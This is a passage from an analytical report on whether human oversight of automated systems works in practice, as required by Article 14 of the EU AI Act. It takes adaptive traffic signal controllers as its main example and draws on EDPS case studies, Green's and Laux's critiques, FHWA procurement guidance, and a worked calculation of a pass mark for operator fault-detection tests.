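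Poland's public employment service shows that staff can have the formal power to override software but little practical ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. A traffic operator whose manager questions every override would be in a similar position.

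Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number they issued, and many went out without a proper review. Staff could stop a wrong notice but had good reason not to. A city that judges its control room only by average vehicle delay would likewise give operators little reason to stop a controller that holds up buses.

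EDPS also doubts that explanations reliably improve oversight. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. EDPS still recommends that systems explain their decisions and, when the stakes are high, prefers models that people can read directly.

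The paper is better evidence that oversight can fail than of how often it fails, because EDPS chose the cases to illustrate failures. Some are also poor examples. EDPS attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to overreliance on automation, although Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. EDPS also reports that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95 per cent of cases, but this could mean that the tool was good.

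Most of the cases concern decisions about individuals, such as benefits or grades, and those decisions can usually wait for a review. Traffic operators often have less time, so the problems EDPS describes could be worse for them.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what these rules expect of them, and that the rules therefore help governments justify faulty or controversial software. Agencies and suppliers can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval.

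The same could happen with a signal controller. Suppose councillors worry that a new controller will delay buses, but approve the purchase because the supplier assures them that an operator can always override it. That assurance doesn't protect the buses, because overriding single decisions doesn't correct a faulty objective.

One answer is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues for when oversight can work: operators need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act, and intentions that fit the role. EDPS also describes oversight as one safeguard among several, not a substitute for a sound system. The AI Act similarly sets accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems in addition to oversight. Those requirements would not help much with the buses, because a controller can pursue the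 wrong objective accurately and robustly.

The condition about intentions may be the hardest to meet. The EDPS cites an experiment by the Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

Another answer, from Laux, is to design institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail. Laux's six principles include written justification for using a system, fixed terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, a right to challenge decisions in court, and publication of the results when organisations test their oversight. Green's proposal is similar, and both would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the software, whereas Article 14 concentrates on what the overseer must be able to do.

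### Planning for adaptive signals in the United States

FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* is US federal guidance for agencies that want to buy adaptive signals. It provides sample text for a "concept of operations", which each agency adapts to its own roads. In it, the agency explains what its present signals can't do, what it wants from new ones, and why simpler methods wouldn't be enough.

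An agency must also choose an objective. The options include smooth flow along a main road, the greatest throughput, fair service for every movement, and short queues where junctions are close together. The agency can choose different objectives for different times of day. Choosing an objective deals with a problem that Article 14 leaves largely to the operator. An agency that had chosen fair service would have a written reason to reject the formula L × D², which doesn't include how long a driver on a side street has waited.

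FHWA also asks agencies to describe failures and maintenance from the viewpoint of everyone involved and to state who does what. It asks them to consider which features of their existing signals could serve as a backup if the adaptive system fails. The checklist also covers maintenance support, which is sensible given the staff shortages reported in the 2010 survey.

The guidance is useful for establishing the controller's purpose, but an agency can complete the whole document without finding out whether its operators would recognise any of the failures it describes.

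### How much understanding is enough

Article 14 requires that operators can "properly understand" a system's relevant capacities and limitations, but it does not specify how much understanding is enough or how to measure it. This could mean being able to recite the controller's objective, predict its next phase, or recognise a stuck detector within four minutes. An operator could have one of these skills without the others.

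Before the July amendments, Article 4, the Act's general rule on training, required organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Organisations must now take measures to support its development, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. For high-risk systems, a city can't rely on Article 4 alone, because Article 26 still requires competent overseers, though it doesn't set a minimum level of competence either.

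EDPS comes closer to a practical method. It recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, citing research in which such exposure reduced automation bias, and that outside auditors check how far operators depend on the software. It also describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into airport X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. Planted faults are therefore already an established technique in live airport screening, but EDPS gives no figures for how well they work and no score that an operator should reach.

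A pass mark would need a fairly long test. If a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that an operator catches more than 80 per cent of faults, catching 14 planted faults in a row would be enough, because an operator who catches 80 per cent would do that only about 4 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁴). But an operator who catches 90 per cent would fail the same test more than three times in four. The test would need about 90 faults, with some misses allowed, for this better operator to pass four times in five. The regulator would also have to limit needless overrides. The pass mark should depend on the system, since missing a fault that delays a bus does far less harm than missing one that leaves a clinic without power.
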